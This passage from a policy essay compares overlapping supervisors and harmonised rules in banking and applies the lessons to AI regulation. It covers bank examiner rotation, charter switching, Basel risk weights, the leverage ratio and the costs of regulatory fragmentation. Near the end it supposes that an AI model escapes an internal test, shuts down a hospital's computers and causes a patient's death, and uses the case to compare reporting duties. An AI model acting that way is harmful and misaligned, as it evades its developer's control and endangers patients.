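| Federally chartered thrift, a savings bank that mainly makes home loans | Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) |

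The FDIC also insures deposits at all these banks, so it can lose money when a bank it doesn't supervise fails.

Examiners visit each bank, review its loans, meet its managers and give it a rating from 1 (best) to 5. Regulators consider a bank sound if it gets a 1 or 2. A 3 or worse can mean more frequent examinations, higher insurance premiums and orders to change how the bank operates, so a lenient examiner can save a bank a lot of money.

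### Two examiners taking turns

When banks choose their supervisors, it is hard to tell which supervisors are stricter, because safe banks may prefer one and risky banks another. A 1994 law, the Riegle Act, happened to provide a way around this problem. Congress wanted to spare state banks two examinations in the same year, so state and federal examiners began to alternate, and banks in the rotation could not choose who examined them next. The examiners usually switched every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks.

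*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this schedule to compare how the two kinds of examiner rated the same banks. It covers about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 state banks between 1996 and 2010. The banks were mostly small, and all had been rated 1 or 2 at their previous examination, since weaker banks don't qualify for the rotation.

Agarwal and colleagues report 3,665 downgrades by federal examiners and 2,281 by state examiners. Of these, 1,886 federal and 844 state downgrades were to a rating of 3 or worse. State examiners partly reversed the federal downgrades, making 1,619 upgrades to the federal examiners' 1,332. On average, a bank's rating was about 0.1 points worse under a federal examiner, which is about a third of its usual variation over time. The gap was widest for management quality, where examiners have the most discretion.

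Banks also reported slightly different accounts depending on who had examined them last. After a federal examination, the share of loans they reported as non-performing (at least 90 days overdue or no longer earning interest) rose by 0.04 percentage points from an average of 1.16%. Their main capital ratio, which measures their cushion against losses, rose by 0.07 points from an average of about 16%, though the evidence for this is weaker. Federal examiners probably made banks report bad loans they already had. Lending grew at the same pace under both supervisors, so the tougher examinations did not visibly reduce credit.

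Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap widened by about half when unemployment in the state was one standard deviation higher, which suggests that state examiners were reluctant to crack down on local banks in hard times. The gap was also wider where fewer examiners were experienced. They found no evidence that state examiners were corrupt or hoped for jobs at the banks they examined.

States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. In states where the failure rate was one standard deviation higher, the gap between federal and state ratings was 40% wider. A bank was also more likely to become a "problem bank" later if federal examiners had rated it much worse than state examiners had, even after allowing for its past ratings.

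This evidence doesn't prove that leniency caused failures, because a recession can both ruin banks and make state examiners more forgiving. Banks also count as problem banks when examiners rate them 4 or 5, so the measure partly reflects how tough the examiners are. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a causal reading would need further assumptions.

### Why taking turns is weaker than checking together

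The most important finding for redundancy concerns the start of the rotation. Until then, state and federal examiners had both overseen these banks in every examination period. Agarwal and colleagues compared the banks, over the two years before and after the change, with similar national banks and thrifts whose supervision changed little. The state banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to the others, and their reported share of non-performing loans fell by 0.15 percentage points.

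Leniency is a more likely explanation for the figures than healthier banks, because under the rotation the same bank gets a better rating and reports fewer bad loans when a state examiner is in charge.

Agarwal and colleagues assume that when both examiners were involved, the stricter one's view prevailed. They could not observe this directly, but their results are consistent with it. If the examiners had met halfway, the average rating would have stayed about the same once they began to alternate.

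The change can let more problems through. Suppose a federal examiner misses or excuses 10% of serious problems, a state examiner misses or excuses 30%, and their mistakes are independent. If both examine a bank every year and either can lower its rating, only 3% of problems get past them. If they alternate, 10% get through in one year and 30% in the next, or 20% on average. The next examiner may catch what the last one missed, but the bank could fail in the year between. The next examiner can also raise a rating that the last one lowered.

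The rotation did reduce disruption for banks, as Congress wanted. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that it was also a sensible division of labour, with a quick check one year and a thorough one the next, because an examiner doing a quick check would have little reason to overturn the findings of a thorough one. State examiners were also most lenient when the local economy was weak and banks most needed careful examination.

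### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors, or CSBS (2012), which represents the state officials, objected in a letter that an earlier draft of the study misdescribed how supervision works. State and federal examiners share findings and often take part in each other's examinations, especially when a downgrade is likely. In a joint examination, both agencies decide the rating together, whichever leads.

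Cooperation of this kind would narrow the gap between state-led and federal-led examinations, so it can't explain the gap. The results also hold when Agarwal and colleagues leave out the larger banks that the FDIC and the states examine jointly.

The letter also said that too much changes between visits for a fair comparison. That is true of any single bank, but across thousands of banks on a fixed schedule, a bank's condition is about as likely to worsen before a state visit as before a federal one.

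CSBS had a stronger case in rejecting the draft's suggestion that banks had captured their state supervisors, and the 2013 version found no support for it. CSBS also made a fair point in its letter that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. Ratings depend on judgement, and a state examiner may know that a local bank is sounder than it looks to federal examiners. The link with failures is evidence against this defence but doesn't disprove it.

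CSBS added that small state banks had not caused the 2008 financial crisis. Federal supervisors oversaw the largest banks and never classed any of those the government rescued as a problem. In November 2008, the OCC was close to having to shut Citigroup's national banks, yet it rated the group's liquidity, its ability to meet demands for cash, a 3. The head of the OCC told the FDIC's board that the rating took account of the rescue the board was about to approve. The rotation study therefore shows that two federal agencies were stricter with small banks than the states were, but it doesn't show that federal supervisors are strict in general.

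### Countrywide chooses a new supervisor

A bank can switch charters without permission from the supervisor it is leaving. The new supervisor should turn away unsound banks, but it may have a financial reason to accept them. The OCC and most state banking departments charge fees to the banks they supervise, and so did the OTS. Washington Mutual, the OTS's largest client, paid 12–15% of the agency's budget, according to a statement from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

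Countrywide, one of the country's biggest mortgage lenders, applied in December 2006 to leave the Fed and the OCC for the OTS. It said publicly that it wanted a single supervisor that specialised in housing. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found other reasons in the company's records. An internal paper described the OTS as less "intrusive" than the Fed and "less sophisticated". The chief executive told colleagues that the Fed, unlike the OTS, was worried about "pay option" loans, which let borrowers choose a low monthly payment while their debt grew. The OCC's lead examiner at the company said its executives thought the OCC's position on property appraisals would kill the business. The OTS had been promoting the advantages of its supervision to lenders.

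This is unusually clear evidence of forum shopping, but the move came too late to explain most of Countrywide's troubles. The OTS approved the move in March 2007, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *OTS Approves Countrywide’s Thrift Charter Bid, Alignment of Regulatory, Business Objectives Complete* (2007). The market for risky mortgages collapsed that July, so Countrywide had made many of its bad loans under its previous supervisors.

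Having several supervisors may have done more damage by slowing them all down. The commission found that opposition from the OTS helped delay the federal agencies' joint guidance on risky mortgages by almost a year. Susan Bies, then a Fed governor, recalled concern that if the Fed treated its own banks strictly, they would be at a disadvantage against mortgage lenders it didn't regulate. A lenient supervisor, or a gap in supervision, can therefore weaken the rules even for firms that never switch supervisors.

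### The dispute over Washington Mutual

Washington Mutual was a thrift with about $300 billion in assets, and its failure in September 2008 was the largest in American banking history. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised it, and the FDIC, as its insurer, could examine it and take enforcement action if the OTS failed to. Despite this apparent redundancy, the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010) shows that the FDIC could do little.

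The FDIC needed permission from the OTS to send in extra examiners. Under a 2002 agreement between the agencies, the FDIC first had to show that the bank posed a heightened risk or was deteriorating, but it needed access to find that out. In 2006 the OTS refused a request, then reversed its decision about two months later. In 2007 it let FDIC examiners in but would not let them read the files on home loans, although lax lending standards were a main cause of the bank's failure.

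The FDIC could not easily overrule the OTS either. To take enforcement action, it normally had to make a formal recommendation, give the OTS 60 days to act, and then get approval from its own board, which included the director of the OTS. FDIC officials considered enforcement in 2008 and decided that persuasion would be easier.

By then the FDIC wanted to lower the bank's rating from 3 to 4 and thought the bank needed another $5 billion in capital. The FDIC's regional office sent its reasons to the OTS in August. When the dispute reached headquarters on 8 September, a senior OTS official replied that the regional offices should finish their own procedure first. The agencies agreed on a rating of 4 on 18 September, and the OTS closed the bank a week later.

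Better access might not have been enough, because the FDIC and the OTS shared a weakness. Both waited for losses to appear before they lowered the bank's rating. Washington Mutual began to slip on the FDIC's own risk scale in 2004, but until 2008 the FDIC agreed with the OTS that the bank deserved a 2, because borrowers were still paying and the bank was profitable. The bank's insurance premiums also depended on the OTS's rating, so it stayed in the cheapest category until early 2008.

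CSBS complained that this case does not belong in a study of state supervisors because no state supervised the bank. But the case does show that a second supervisor offers little protection if the first controls its access to evidence. Senate investigators found that the OTS had long promoted the interests of the firms it regulated, according to The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* (2011).

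Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The act also made it harder for a bank to escape its supervisor in the middle of a dispute. It generally barred a bank from switching charters while under certain agreements or orders to fix its problems, and regulators rarely granted exceptions, according to Bank Director's *Is the Grass Greener*.

### Do banks get better ratings by switching?

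*The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) looks beyond Countrywide for a general pattern in examinations of small and medium-sized banks between 1993 and 2012. Among national banks rated 3, about two thirds of those that switched to a state charter got a better rating at the next examination, compared with about a third of those that kept their charter. Among state banks rated 3, about half of those that switched got a better rating, compared with about a third of those that didn't.

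The banks that switched may have been improving anyway, or the new supervisors may have accepted only the best applicants. To separate these explanations from leniency, Rezende used differences in supervisors' fees. Two equally sound banks may save different amounts by switching because one is slightly larger and falls into another fee band. If banks that switch for this reason also get better ratings, their soundness is unlikely to explain the improvement. Rezende found that ratings improved greatly after switches in both directions, with the chance of a rating of 1 or 2 rising to almost 100%.

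The method has a weakness, since Rezende had to apply the states' 2013 fees to the whole period. But another result supports the same conclusion. Among banks with the same rating, those that had switched supervisors were more likely to fail, so their ratings probably made them look safer than they were.

Ratings improved after switches in both directions, so lenient states can't be the only explanation. Both state and federal supervisors seem to have been generous to newcomers. Colonial Bank changed supervisors three times in 11 years. The last change came in 2008, when the OCC was preparing to downgrade it, and the bank failed the next year.

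Banks also switched charters for ordinary reasons. The Richmond Fed reports that after the crisis most switches were by small banks moving to state charters, and quotes a law professor who says a state supervisor is more likely to answer a small bank's phone call. Other banks wanted lower fees or had merged with a bank that held a different charter.

Research on how banks perform after switching supervisors is mixed. In early work summarised in American Banker's *Research Scan*, the economist Richard Rosen found that banks that switched between 1980 and 1993 did worse than similar banks that stayed. He suspected that managers wanted examiners who didn't know the bank. But Rosen's *Is Three a Crowd* (2003) found some benefits from competition among federal supervisors, which seemed to specialise in ways that helped banks change strategy.

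The Cato Institute (2009), a libertarian think tank, defends the freedom to switch, arguing that regulators behave more responsibly when firms can leave. It was responding to a *Washington Post* investigation, which found that at least 30 banks had escaped federal action since 2000 by moving to state supervision. Both views can be right, because switching lets sound banks get away from petty supervisors but also lets unsound banks avoid diligent ones. Rules on switching therefore have to distinguish between the two kinds of bank. The Dodd-Frank restriction tries to do this by stopping banks with unresolved problems from switching while leaving most banks free to move.

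### Keeping the overlap and removing the shopping

Whether two supervisors protect people better than one depends first on whether the firm can choose between them. Overlap is more useful when the firm must answer to both, or when someone else decides which one supervises it.

It also matters which finding stands. If the stricter one stands, a lenient supervisor can't cancel the work of a tough one, but there will be more false alarms. If the latest finding replaces earlier ones, as in the rotation, each supervisor can undo the other's findings. A compromise would be to keep a serious downgrade in force until both supervisors agree that the bank has fixed the problem.

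Supervisors also need to share what they find. Vineyard Bank moved from state supervision to the OCC in 2006, after OCC examiners gave it a rating of 2. According to Rezende, an OCC official later said the examiners had not known what the previous supervisors had done about problems at the bank, and that knowing would have affected the rating. The bank failed in 2009. Supervisors who share evidence should still reach their ratings separately.

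Legislators writing AI rules could easily repeat the mistake of rotating supervisors. If a state office and a federal office took turns testing a developer's new models, half the models would be released after only the more lenient office had tested them. The stricter bank examiner returns to the same bank a year later, but the stricter AI office may next test a different model, while the one it never tested is already in use.

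Auditors that developers choose and pay would have the same incentive to keep a large client happy as the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) had. A regulator could assign the auditors instead, or bar a developer from changing auditors while a serious finding is unresolved.

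## Did common international rules make banks fail together?

Before 2008, American supervisors often disagreed about individual banks, but they and supervisors in most other rich countries measured a bank's safety cushion in much the same way. The method came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland, and now has members from 28 jurisdictions. The committee can't make law, so its members agree on standards, the *Basel accords*, and each country writes them into its own rules.

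The accords mainly concern *capital*, the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and lenders. A bank with $100 of assets and $8 of capital can lose up to $8 and still repay its depositors and lenders.

There are two main reasons to harmonise capital rules. Banks lend to one another across borders, so a failure in one country causes losses in others. Capital is also expensive, so a country that requires less of it gives its banks an advantage and puts pressure on other countries to lower their requirements. The purpose stated in the opening sentence of the first accord, of July 1988, was "international convergence", as Global Network for Advanced Management's *Is Making Banks Follow the Same Rules a Bad Idea?* (2015) notes.

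### How a risk weight works

The accord required banks to hold capital equal to 8% of their risk-weighted assets. Each type of asset had a *risk weight*, and a bank multiplied the asset's value by the weight and then by 8%. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, works through the main cases in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation* (2019). A business loan had a weight of 100%, so a $1,000 loan needed $80 of capital. A home mortgage of the same size had a weight of 50% and needed $40.

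A *mortgage-backed security* is a claim on the payments from a large pool of mortgages. If a rating agency judged one safe enough, its weight was only 20%, so a bank needed $16 of capital to hold $1,000 of it. A bank with $80 of capital could therefore make one $1,000 business loan or buy $5,000 of mortgage securities. If the assets lost 2% of their value, the bank with the loan would lose $20, a quarter of its capital, while the bank with the securities would lose $100 and be insolvent.

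### Romano's argument

Romano argues that these weights helped turn an American mortgage crisis into a global one. She starts from how little regulators can know. When the committee chose the weights in the 1980s, mortgages went mostly to people with good credit, so treating them as safer than business loans was reasonable, though the choice also reflected governments' wish to encourage home ownership. By the mid-2000s, lenders were making *subprime* mortgages to people with poor credit, who were expected to repay by refinancing as house prices rose. Rating agencies gave the safest claims on these loans the same high ratings as before, so banks needed no extra capital for them.

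Better forecasting would not fully solve the problem, because banks respond to each rule in ways regulators didn't foresee. Experts also disagree about what to measure. Romano cites a survey that found 31 measures of *systemic risk*, the risk that trouble in the financial system will damage the wider economy.

When many countries share a rule, a mistake in it gives all their banks the same incentive. Subprime securities paid more than safer ones but required no more capital, so banks in many countries bought them. When prices fell, these banks lost money at the same time. Banks that used similar risk models, often with regulators' encouragement, also sold together, which pushed prices down further. The shared rule had become a common cause of failure, and it was slow to correct because many countries had to agree on any change.

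Romano concludes that harmonisation can increase the risk it is meant to reduce. In a lecture reported by Global Network for Advanced Management, she said that if banks had faced different incentives, "maybe the crisis would have been contained in the U.S." She objects specifically to common rules that steer banks towards particular assets, and thinks a shared rule that didn't do so would be less dangerous.

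### Did the rules really steer banks?

There is good evidence that capital rules influenced what banks did. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied *conduits*, separate companies that banks set up to buy long-term assets such as mortgage securities. The conduits paid for these assets by borrowing from investors, typically for 30 days or less. The banks guaranteed most of this debt, so they kept the risk.

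Banks had to hold as much capital for a full guarantee as for owning the assets. They therefore wrote guarantees that would lapse if the assets defaulted, but defined default so that investors would almost always be repaid first. American regulators treated these guarantees as covering only a shortage of cash. At first they required no capital for such guarantees, and from 2004 they required a tenth of the amount for a full guarantee.

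Banks with less capital relative to their assets used these guarantees more. The market stopped growing in 2001, when regulators were considering stricter requirements, and started growing again after they decided against a large increase. By July 2007 conduits owed $1.3 trillion. In August investors began refusing to renew their loans, and the banks had to pay. Acharya and colleagues estimate that banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion on the assets, while investors with this kind of guarantee got all their money back. The damage extended to banks outside the United States, which, according to figures that Romano cites, had sponsored more than half of the conduit debt that commercial banks raised in dollars.

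The same study contains evidence against blaming the common rules. Spain and Portugal followed the Basel accords but did not allow the capital-saving guarantees, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Capital rules mattered, but countries under the same accords could make different choices about them. Many Spanish savings banks still got into trouble later, through ordinary property loans at home.

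Banks under similar rules also behaved very differently. At the start of 2007, the conduits of the Dutch bank ABN Amro owed more than twice the bank's core capital. Conduit debt was about equal to core capital at Citigroup, 45% of it at HSBC, and almost zero at Wells Fargo. The official capital ratios hid much of this variation. ABN Amro reported risk-weighted core capital of 8.5% and Bank of America 8.6%, although ABN Amro's conduits were more than four times as large as Bank of America's relative to capital. Canada's banks also followed Basel, and none failed in the crisis.

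Some of the mistakes were American. The United States was still moving to the second accord, Basel II, when the crisis began, and it had introduced the low weight for highly rated securities in a rule of its own. Basel sets minimums, so American regulators could have demanded more capital for subprime mortgages without anyone's consent. Romano acknowledges this and says politicians of both parties wanted more people to own homes. Nonbank lenders also made many of the mortgages.

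Large losses also occurred outside commercial banking, at the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG. The investment banks are weaker counterexamples than they seem, because they had joined a voluntary American programme that measured capital by Basel's methods. Romano replies that banks held more mortgage securities, in more concentrated amounts, than insurers, pension funds or hedge funds did. The low weights would explain that pattern, but another reason is that some banks had not yet sold securities they had created.

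The rules probably made the crisis worse by letting banks in many countries hold little capital against the same kinds of securities. It is much less certain that different rules would have kept the crisis inside the United States, because foreign banks might have bought the securities anyway for their high ratings and returns.

### Banks that copy one another

Banks can become too similar even if no rule pushes them to. Goodhart and Wagner (2012), in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system*, give several reasons. A government may let one bank fail but will probably rescue many that fail together, so making the same bets as other banks offers some safety. Managers are less likely to be fired for losses that their rivals share. And no bank bears the extra risk that its similarity creates for others.

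Supervisors encourage banks to spread their investments widely. When banks all do this in the same way, they are protected against moderate losses, but a large loss can make them all fail together. Suppose ten banks each have $100 of assets and $8 of capital, and there are ten kinds of asset. If each bank specialises in a different kind and one kind loses half its value, one bank loses $50 and fails. If every bank instead holds $10 of each kind, they each lose $5 and survive. But if that kind becomes worthless, each bank loses $10 and all ten fail.

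Goodhart and Wagner propose requiring more capital from banks whose profits or share prices move most closely with those of other banks. Regulators would rank banks against one another, because all banks tend to move together in a crisis. They could keep the average requirement unchanged and let each bank choose the cheapest way to become less like the rest. However, share prices may not reveal a shared weakness until investors notice it.

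This proposal would encourage banks to differ even if every country adopted it identically, while different national rulebooks could all favour the same assets. Variety in what banks do prevents them from failing together, and different national rules are only one way to get that variety.

### Permission to depart from Basel

*For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (Romano, 2014) proposes keeping the accords but letting countries depart from them. A country would submit a proposed departure to other members for review. They would monitor the effects of any departure they approved and withdraw permission if it increased systemic risk worldwide. A country might, for example, replace risk weights with a simple limit on total borrowing and a requirement to issue debt that absorbs losses before other debt does. Regulators elsewhere could then compare the results.

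Critics can object that if a country's banks owe money abroad, a failed experiment there also hurts countries that never agreed to take part. Review is supposed to prevent this, but Romano's own doubts about measuring systemic risk apply to the reviewers too, and they may not recognize a dangerous departure until banks start to fail. Her best reply is that she asks for only limited diversity, and that a mistake in a few countries should do less harm than the same mistake everywhere.

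Reviewers may also go easy on one another. Romano reports that Basel's members had counted some doubtful items, such as deferred tax assets in Japan and mortgage-servicing rights in the United States, as core capital because they mattered to particular countries' banks. When the committee tightened the definition after the crisis, it still allowed these items up to a limit. Countries that bargain this way over a common rule could also bargain over exceptions to it, approving another country's exception in return for approval of their own.

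Another risk is that governments might use the procedure to compete for banks by loosening their rules. Dieter and Higgott (2011), in *Eggs in the wrong basket?*, favour varied national rules and admit that firms will move to less restricted markets, but they think a well-regulated financial sector at home is worth more than the business lost. They cite the "Swiss finish", under which Switzerland asked its two largest banks for an extra 6% of core capital. Basel already allows this because it sets only a minimum. Replacing risk weights is a harder case, because the new rule would be stricter for some assets and looser for others. Extra capital also has limits, since depositors still fled one of the two Swiss banks, Credit Suisse, in 2023, and the government arranged its sale to the other.

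### The leverage ratio

The United States departed from the Basel method before the crisis. It had long required banks to meet a *leverage ratio*, which compares capital with total assets without weighting the assets by risk. It kept this requirement as it moved to Basel II, which let the largest banks use their own risk models and generally hold less capital.

The table shows how the two measures work together for a bank that holds $1,000 of a single asset. It assumes a leverage ratio of 4% and treats all capital as the same, although the real rules use slightly different definitions. The bank has to meet both requirements, so it must hold the larger of the two amounts of capital.

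| Asset | Capital under risk weights | Capital under the leverage ratio | Capital the bank needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business loan | $80 | $40 | $80 |
| Home mortgage | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| Highly rated mortgage security | $16 | $40 | $40 |
| US government bond | $0 | $40 | $40 |

The leverage ratio is a crude measure, but its errors differ from those of risk weights. If regulators set the risk weight for mortgage securities too low, the leverage ratio still requires some capital. Used alone, it would encourage banks to swap government bonds for riskier loans, because both require the same capital and the loans pay more. Risk weights prevent that by requiring more capital for the loans. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2025) describes the two as complementary, with each covering risks that the other misses.

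There is some evidence that the second measure, the leverage ratio, helped. Romano cites the economist Ashoka Mody, who found that European banks had borrowed more heavily than American ones before the crisis, partly because they followed Basel II and had no such limit. Canada also limited its banks' total assets relative to capital. But Washington Mutual and Citigroup were subject to the American leverage ratio and still got into trouble. The ratio also did not count assets that accounting rules let banks leave off their balance sheets.

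After the crisis, the Basel Committee added a leverage ratio to its third accord, Basel III, and published the detailed framework in 2014. A method that had survived only in national rules thus became part of the international standard, as some of California's car rules had become national ones. The United States went further, requiring its largest banking groups to have capital of at least 3% of their total exposure, which includes some off-balance-sheet items, plus a buffer of 2%. Regulators considered those groups' main banks well capitalised only if they had at least 6%.

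American regulators have since loosened these requirements. Under a rule that took effect on 1 April 2026, a large group's buffer is half of a surcharge based on features such as its size and complexity. A group with a surcharge of 2% now needs a leverage ratio of 4% instead of 5%. For the banks inside these groups, the buffer can't exceed 1%, so their requirement is at most 4%. The agencies said the old requirement too often determined how much capital a bank needed, which discouraged safe, low-profit business such as trading government bonds. Some supporters also welcomed the closer match with Basel.

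Opponents told the agencies that banks would use the freed capital for riskier business or pay it out to shareholders. Some also argued that the leverage ratio should be more than a backstop, because risk weights can miss dangers even in government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In October, the Fed's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, said that banks were using the extra room to hold more government bonds (Campbell 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). Supporters had predicted this, but it doesn't show how the banks would cope with a crisis.

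American banks with less than $10 billion in assets can also choose a simpler regime built around a leverage ratio, which regulators voted in April to lower from 9% to 8%, according to Orrick's *Prudential regulators finalize Community Bank Leverage Ratio modifications* (2026). The United States therefore already lets some banks opt out of risk weights, much as Romano would let some countries do.

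Risk weights are changing too. In March 2026 the three federal agencies replaced a disputed 2023 plan for applying the latest Basel standards (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). On 1 December Bowman told Congress that she expected the Fed to adopt its final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman: Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026). Wiener expects the new approach to draw banks back into home lending (*New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, 2026). If that happens, capital rules will again steer many banks towards the same business, though not necessarily towards bad loans.

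### What a shared error would look like in AI

Like a risk weight, a compute threshold in AI law uses something easy to measure as a stand-in for danger. If every country required safety checks only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in California's SB 53, developers would have a reason to stay just below it. If better methods also halved the computing needed for a given level of ability each year, then after two years developers could match the abilities of a model at the threshold with 2.5 × 10^25 operations, and no country would require them to check the result.

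The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations would still cover that model. But after another two years, a model with the same abilities would need only about 6 × 10^24 operations, so the EU's threshold would miss it too. Setting two different thresholds for operations delays the failure but doesn't remove its cause. The equivalent of a leverage ratio would measure something other than operations, such as how many people use a model or how well it performs on dangerous tasks. A law could require checks for any model that met either the operations threshold or this second criterion. This would also cover some harmless models, just as the leverage ratio requires banks to hold capital against safe bonds.

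A single safety test used everywhere would carry a similar risk, because a danger it didn't measure could go undetected in every country at once.

Containing a mistake within one country, as Romano hoped to do, is harder with AI. A bank's losses fall first on its owners and lenders, but people anywhere can copy a model once its developer publishes it. A country with a better rule can still help others find their mistakes if it publishes the results. An international agreement could let a country replace the common threshold with its own measure, provided it reports which models each would have caught.

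## What do differing rules cost, and who pays?

Letting authorities write different rules may keep one mistake from spreading everywhere, but anyone subject to several authorities has to follow all their rules. A 30-person company that sells applicant-ranking software in Europe and several American states, for example, faces four kinds of cost, and a remedy for one may not reduce another.

A company has to learn which rules apply to it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) cites collections of more than 200 American AI laws and regulations and more than 1,400 AI-related standards, and says that firms don't know which ones to follow or which auditors to hire. A company with 30 employees needs about as much time to learn the rules as one with 30,000, because both have to read the same laws.

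It may also have to do the same work twice, for example by testing the software for bias once for each authority. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one jurisdiction can classify a system as low risk and another can classify it as high risk, which leads to duplicate assessments.

If making separate versions is too expensive, a company will build its product to the strictest rule and sell it everywhere. Customers in places with looser rules then pay for and receive protection that their own legislators didn't require. Whether this is a loss depends on whether the strict rule is a good one.

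Finally, staff who face many overlapping demands may concentrate on paperwork and do less to make the product safe. Unlike the other three drawbacks, this one reduces the protection that the rules are meant to provide.

### What fragmentation costs American companies

The best general evidence comes from the US federal government, where several agencies often regulate the same subject. In *Regulatory Fragmentation*, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025) measured how widely each subject is spread across agencies and what happened to the regulated companies.

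Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured how fragmented each regulatory topic is across agencies, using the Federal Register, the daily publication in which agencies announce rules, proposals, hearings and enforcement actions. Software sorted its text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics. For each topic and year, they calculated each agency's share of the words and subtracted the sum of the squared shares from one. A topic split 5% to 95% between two agencies scores 1 − (0.05² + 0.95²), or about 0.1. An even split between two agencies scores 0.5, and many agencies with small shares bring the score close to 1. In the 2022 draft of their paper, the least fragmented topics include nuclear materials, at under 0.4, and the most fragmented include freedom of information, at about 0.95.

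A company's score is the average of the topics' scores, weighted by how much of its annual report deals with each topic. A company whose report is split evenly between a topic scoring 0.9 and one scoring 0.5 would score 0.7.

When a company's score rose, its overheads tended to rise the next year, while its productivity, profitability and growth tended to fall. This held after Kalmenovitz and colleagues allowed for the total amount of regulation and the number of subjects the company dealt with. In the draft, a rise of one standard deviation in the score goes with extra overheads of about one cent for every dollar of assets. Productivity falls by about 3% of its standard deviation, and return on assets by about 5% of its own. These effects are modest for any one company but apply across much of the economy. Companies whose scores rose also hired more people, probably to deal with the extra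 requirements.

According to the published version, small companies fared worse. Fragmentation made them more likely to leave an industry and discouraged new companies from entering. The draft estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in fragmentation leaves a company with about six fewer competitors. The median company had 26. Large companies may therefore benefit from differing rules if they can handle the burden and their rivals can't.

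Kalmenovitz and colleagues used documents that several agencies had written together to separate duplication from inconsistency. Two agencies might both require a company to report its pollution, which is duplication. If one requires metric units and the other imperial, the rules are also inconsistent. Agencies that write a rule together are unlikely to make that mistake. The effect on overheads was about a fifth smaller for companies that dealt mainly with topics on which agencies wrote jointly (0.432 against 0.545).

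Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that inconsistency costs more than duplication. The overhead figures support this only loosely, because four fifths of the effect remained on topics where agencies mostly worked together. But some documents on those topics still came from a single agency, so part of the remaining effect may also reflect inconsistency.

The study is a limited guide to AI because it covers listed companies and federal agencies, while AI developers mostly face differences between states and between countries. Its word counts also can't show whether two agencies regulate the same conduct or have divided a subject neatly between them, as many of the police forces in Ostrom's survey had. It measures only companies' losses and leaves out any benefit to the public. Kalmenovitz and colleagues say that their results don't settle whether federal regulation works, and that a duplicate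 requirement could add assurance.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that companies facing more fragmentation spent less on lobbying, perhaps because they couldn't tell which agency to lobby. This fits Elinor Ostrom's view that several centres of power are harder to capture than one. But the researchers also found that regulators were more likely to be promoted when their agency moved into subjects outside its core expertise, so some overlap may exist because it helps officials' careers.

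### What is known about AI

There are few good figures on what differing AI rules cost, and much of the work from 2025 and 2026 describes the burden without measuring it. Faveri and colleagues draw lessons from other fields, including nanotechnology and telecommunications. Their report was funded by Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. They declare no conflict of interest, but Google sells AI in many countries and would save money if the rules matched. Wasi and colleagues, who work at universities and a research laboratory, argue in a position paper that mismatched rules burden small and medium-sized firms most and favour large incumbents, but they don't survey what firms spend.

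The American laws on frontier models spare small companies some of the cost. Suppose complying with one more state's law costs $1 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the point at which SB 53's heaviest duties begin, but 5% for one with revenue of $20 million. Every developer of a frontier model must still report incidents, whatever its revenue. New York will also make large developers pay a "required share" as well as file ownership statements, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*.

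The harm from confusion is harder to estimate than a fee. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) analysed more than 500 AI standards and describes organisations that can't decide which of several competing standards to adopt. Most of the standards are voluntary and many are vague, so a company can choose an easy one, complete its checklist and advertise the result. Auditors then struggle to judge whether the company has done anything meaningful.

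Schiff cites a study that found more than 250 technical standards in a single laptop, and laptops work, so the number of standards alone doesn't explain the cost of differing rules. Most of those standards probably cover different parts, and an engineer can test whether a plug fits its socket. Two standards for fair AI may cover the same decision but define fairness differently, and no simple test can show which definition is right.

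Schiff's analysis is good evidence that AI standards overlap, but a study of standards can't measure how much safety work companies give up because of them. Superficial compliance is also possible with a single standard, since, as Schiff notes, any badly designed standard for company procedures can turn into box-ticking. To isolate the effect of overlap, researchers could record how safety staff divide their time between testing models and documenting the tests, before and after a new rule is introduced.

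### One incident, three reports

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer learns that one of its models has escaped from an internal test and shut down a hospital's computers, and that a patient has died as a result. The model is large enough to fall under California's and New York's laws. The developer also sells it in the EU and has signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models.

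The table draws on AGORA's text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and the EU code as the Commission published it in July 2025. New York's definition comes from Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice | What the difference adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
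| What counts | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Much the same | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Information |
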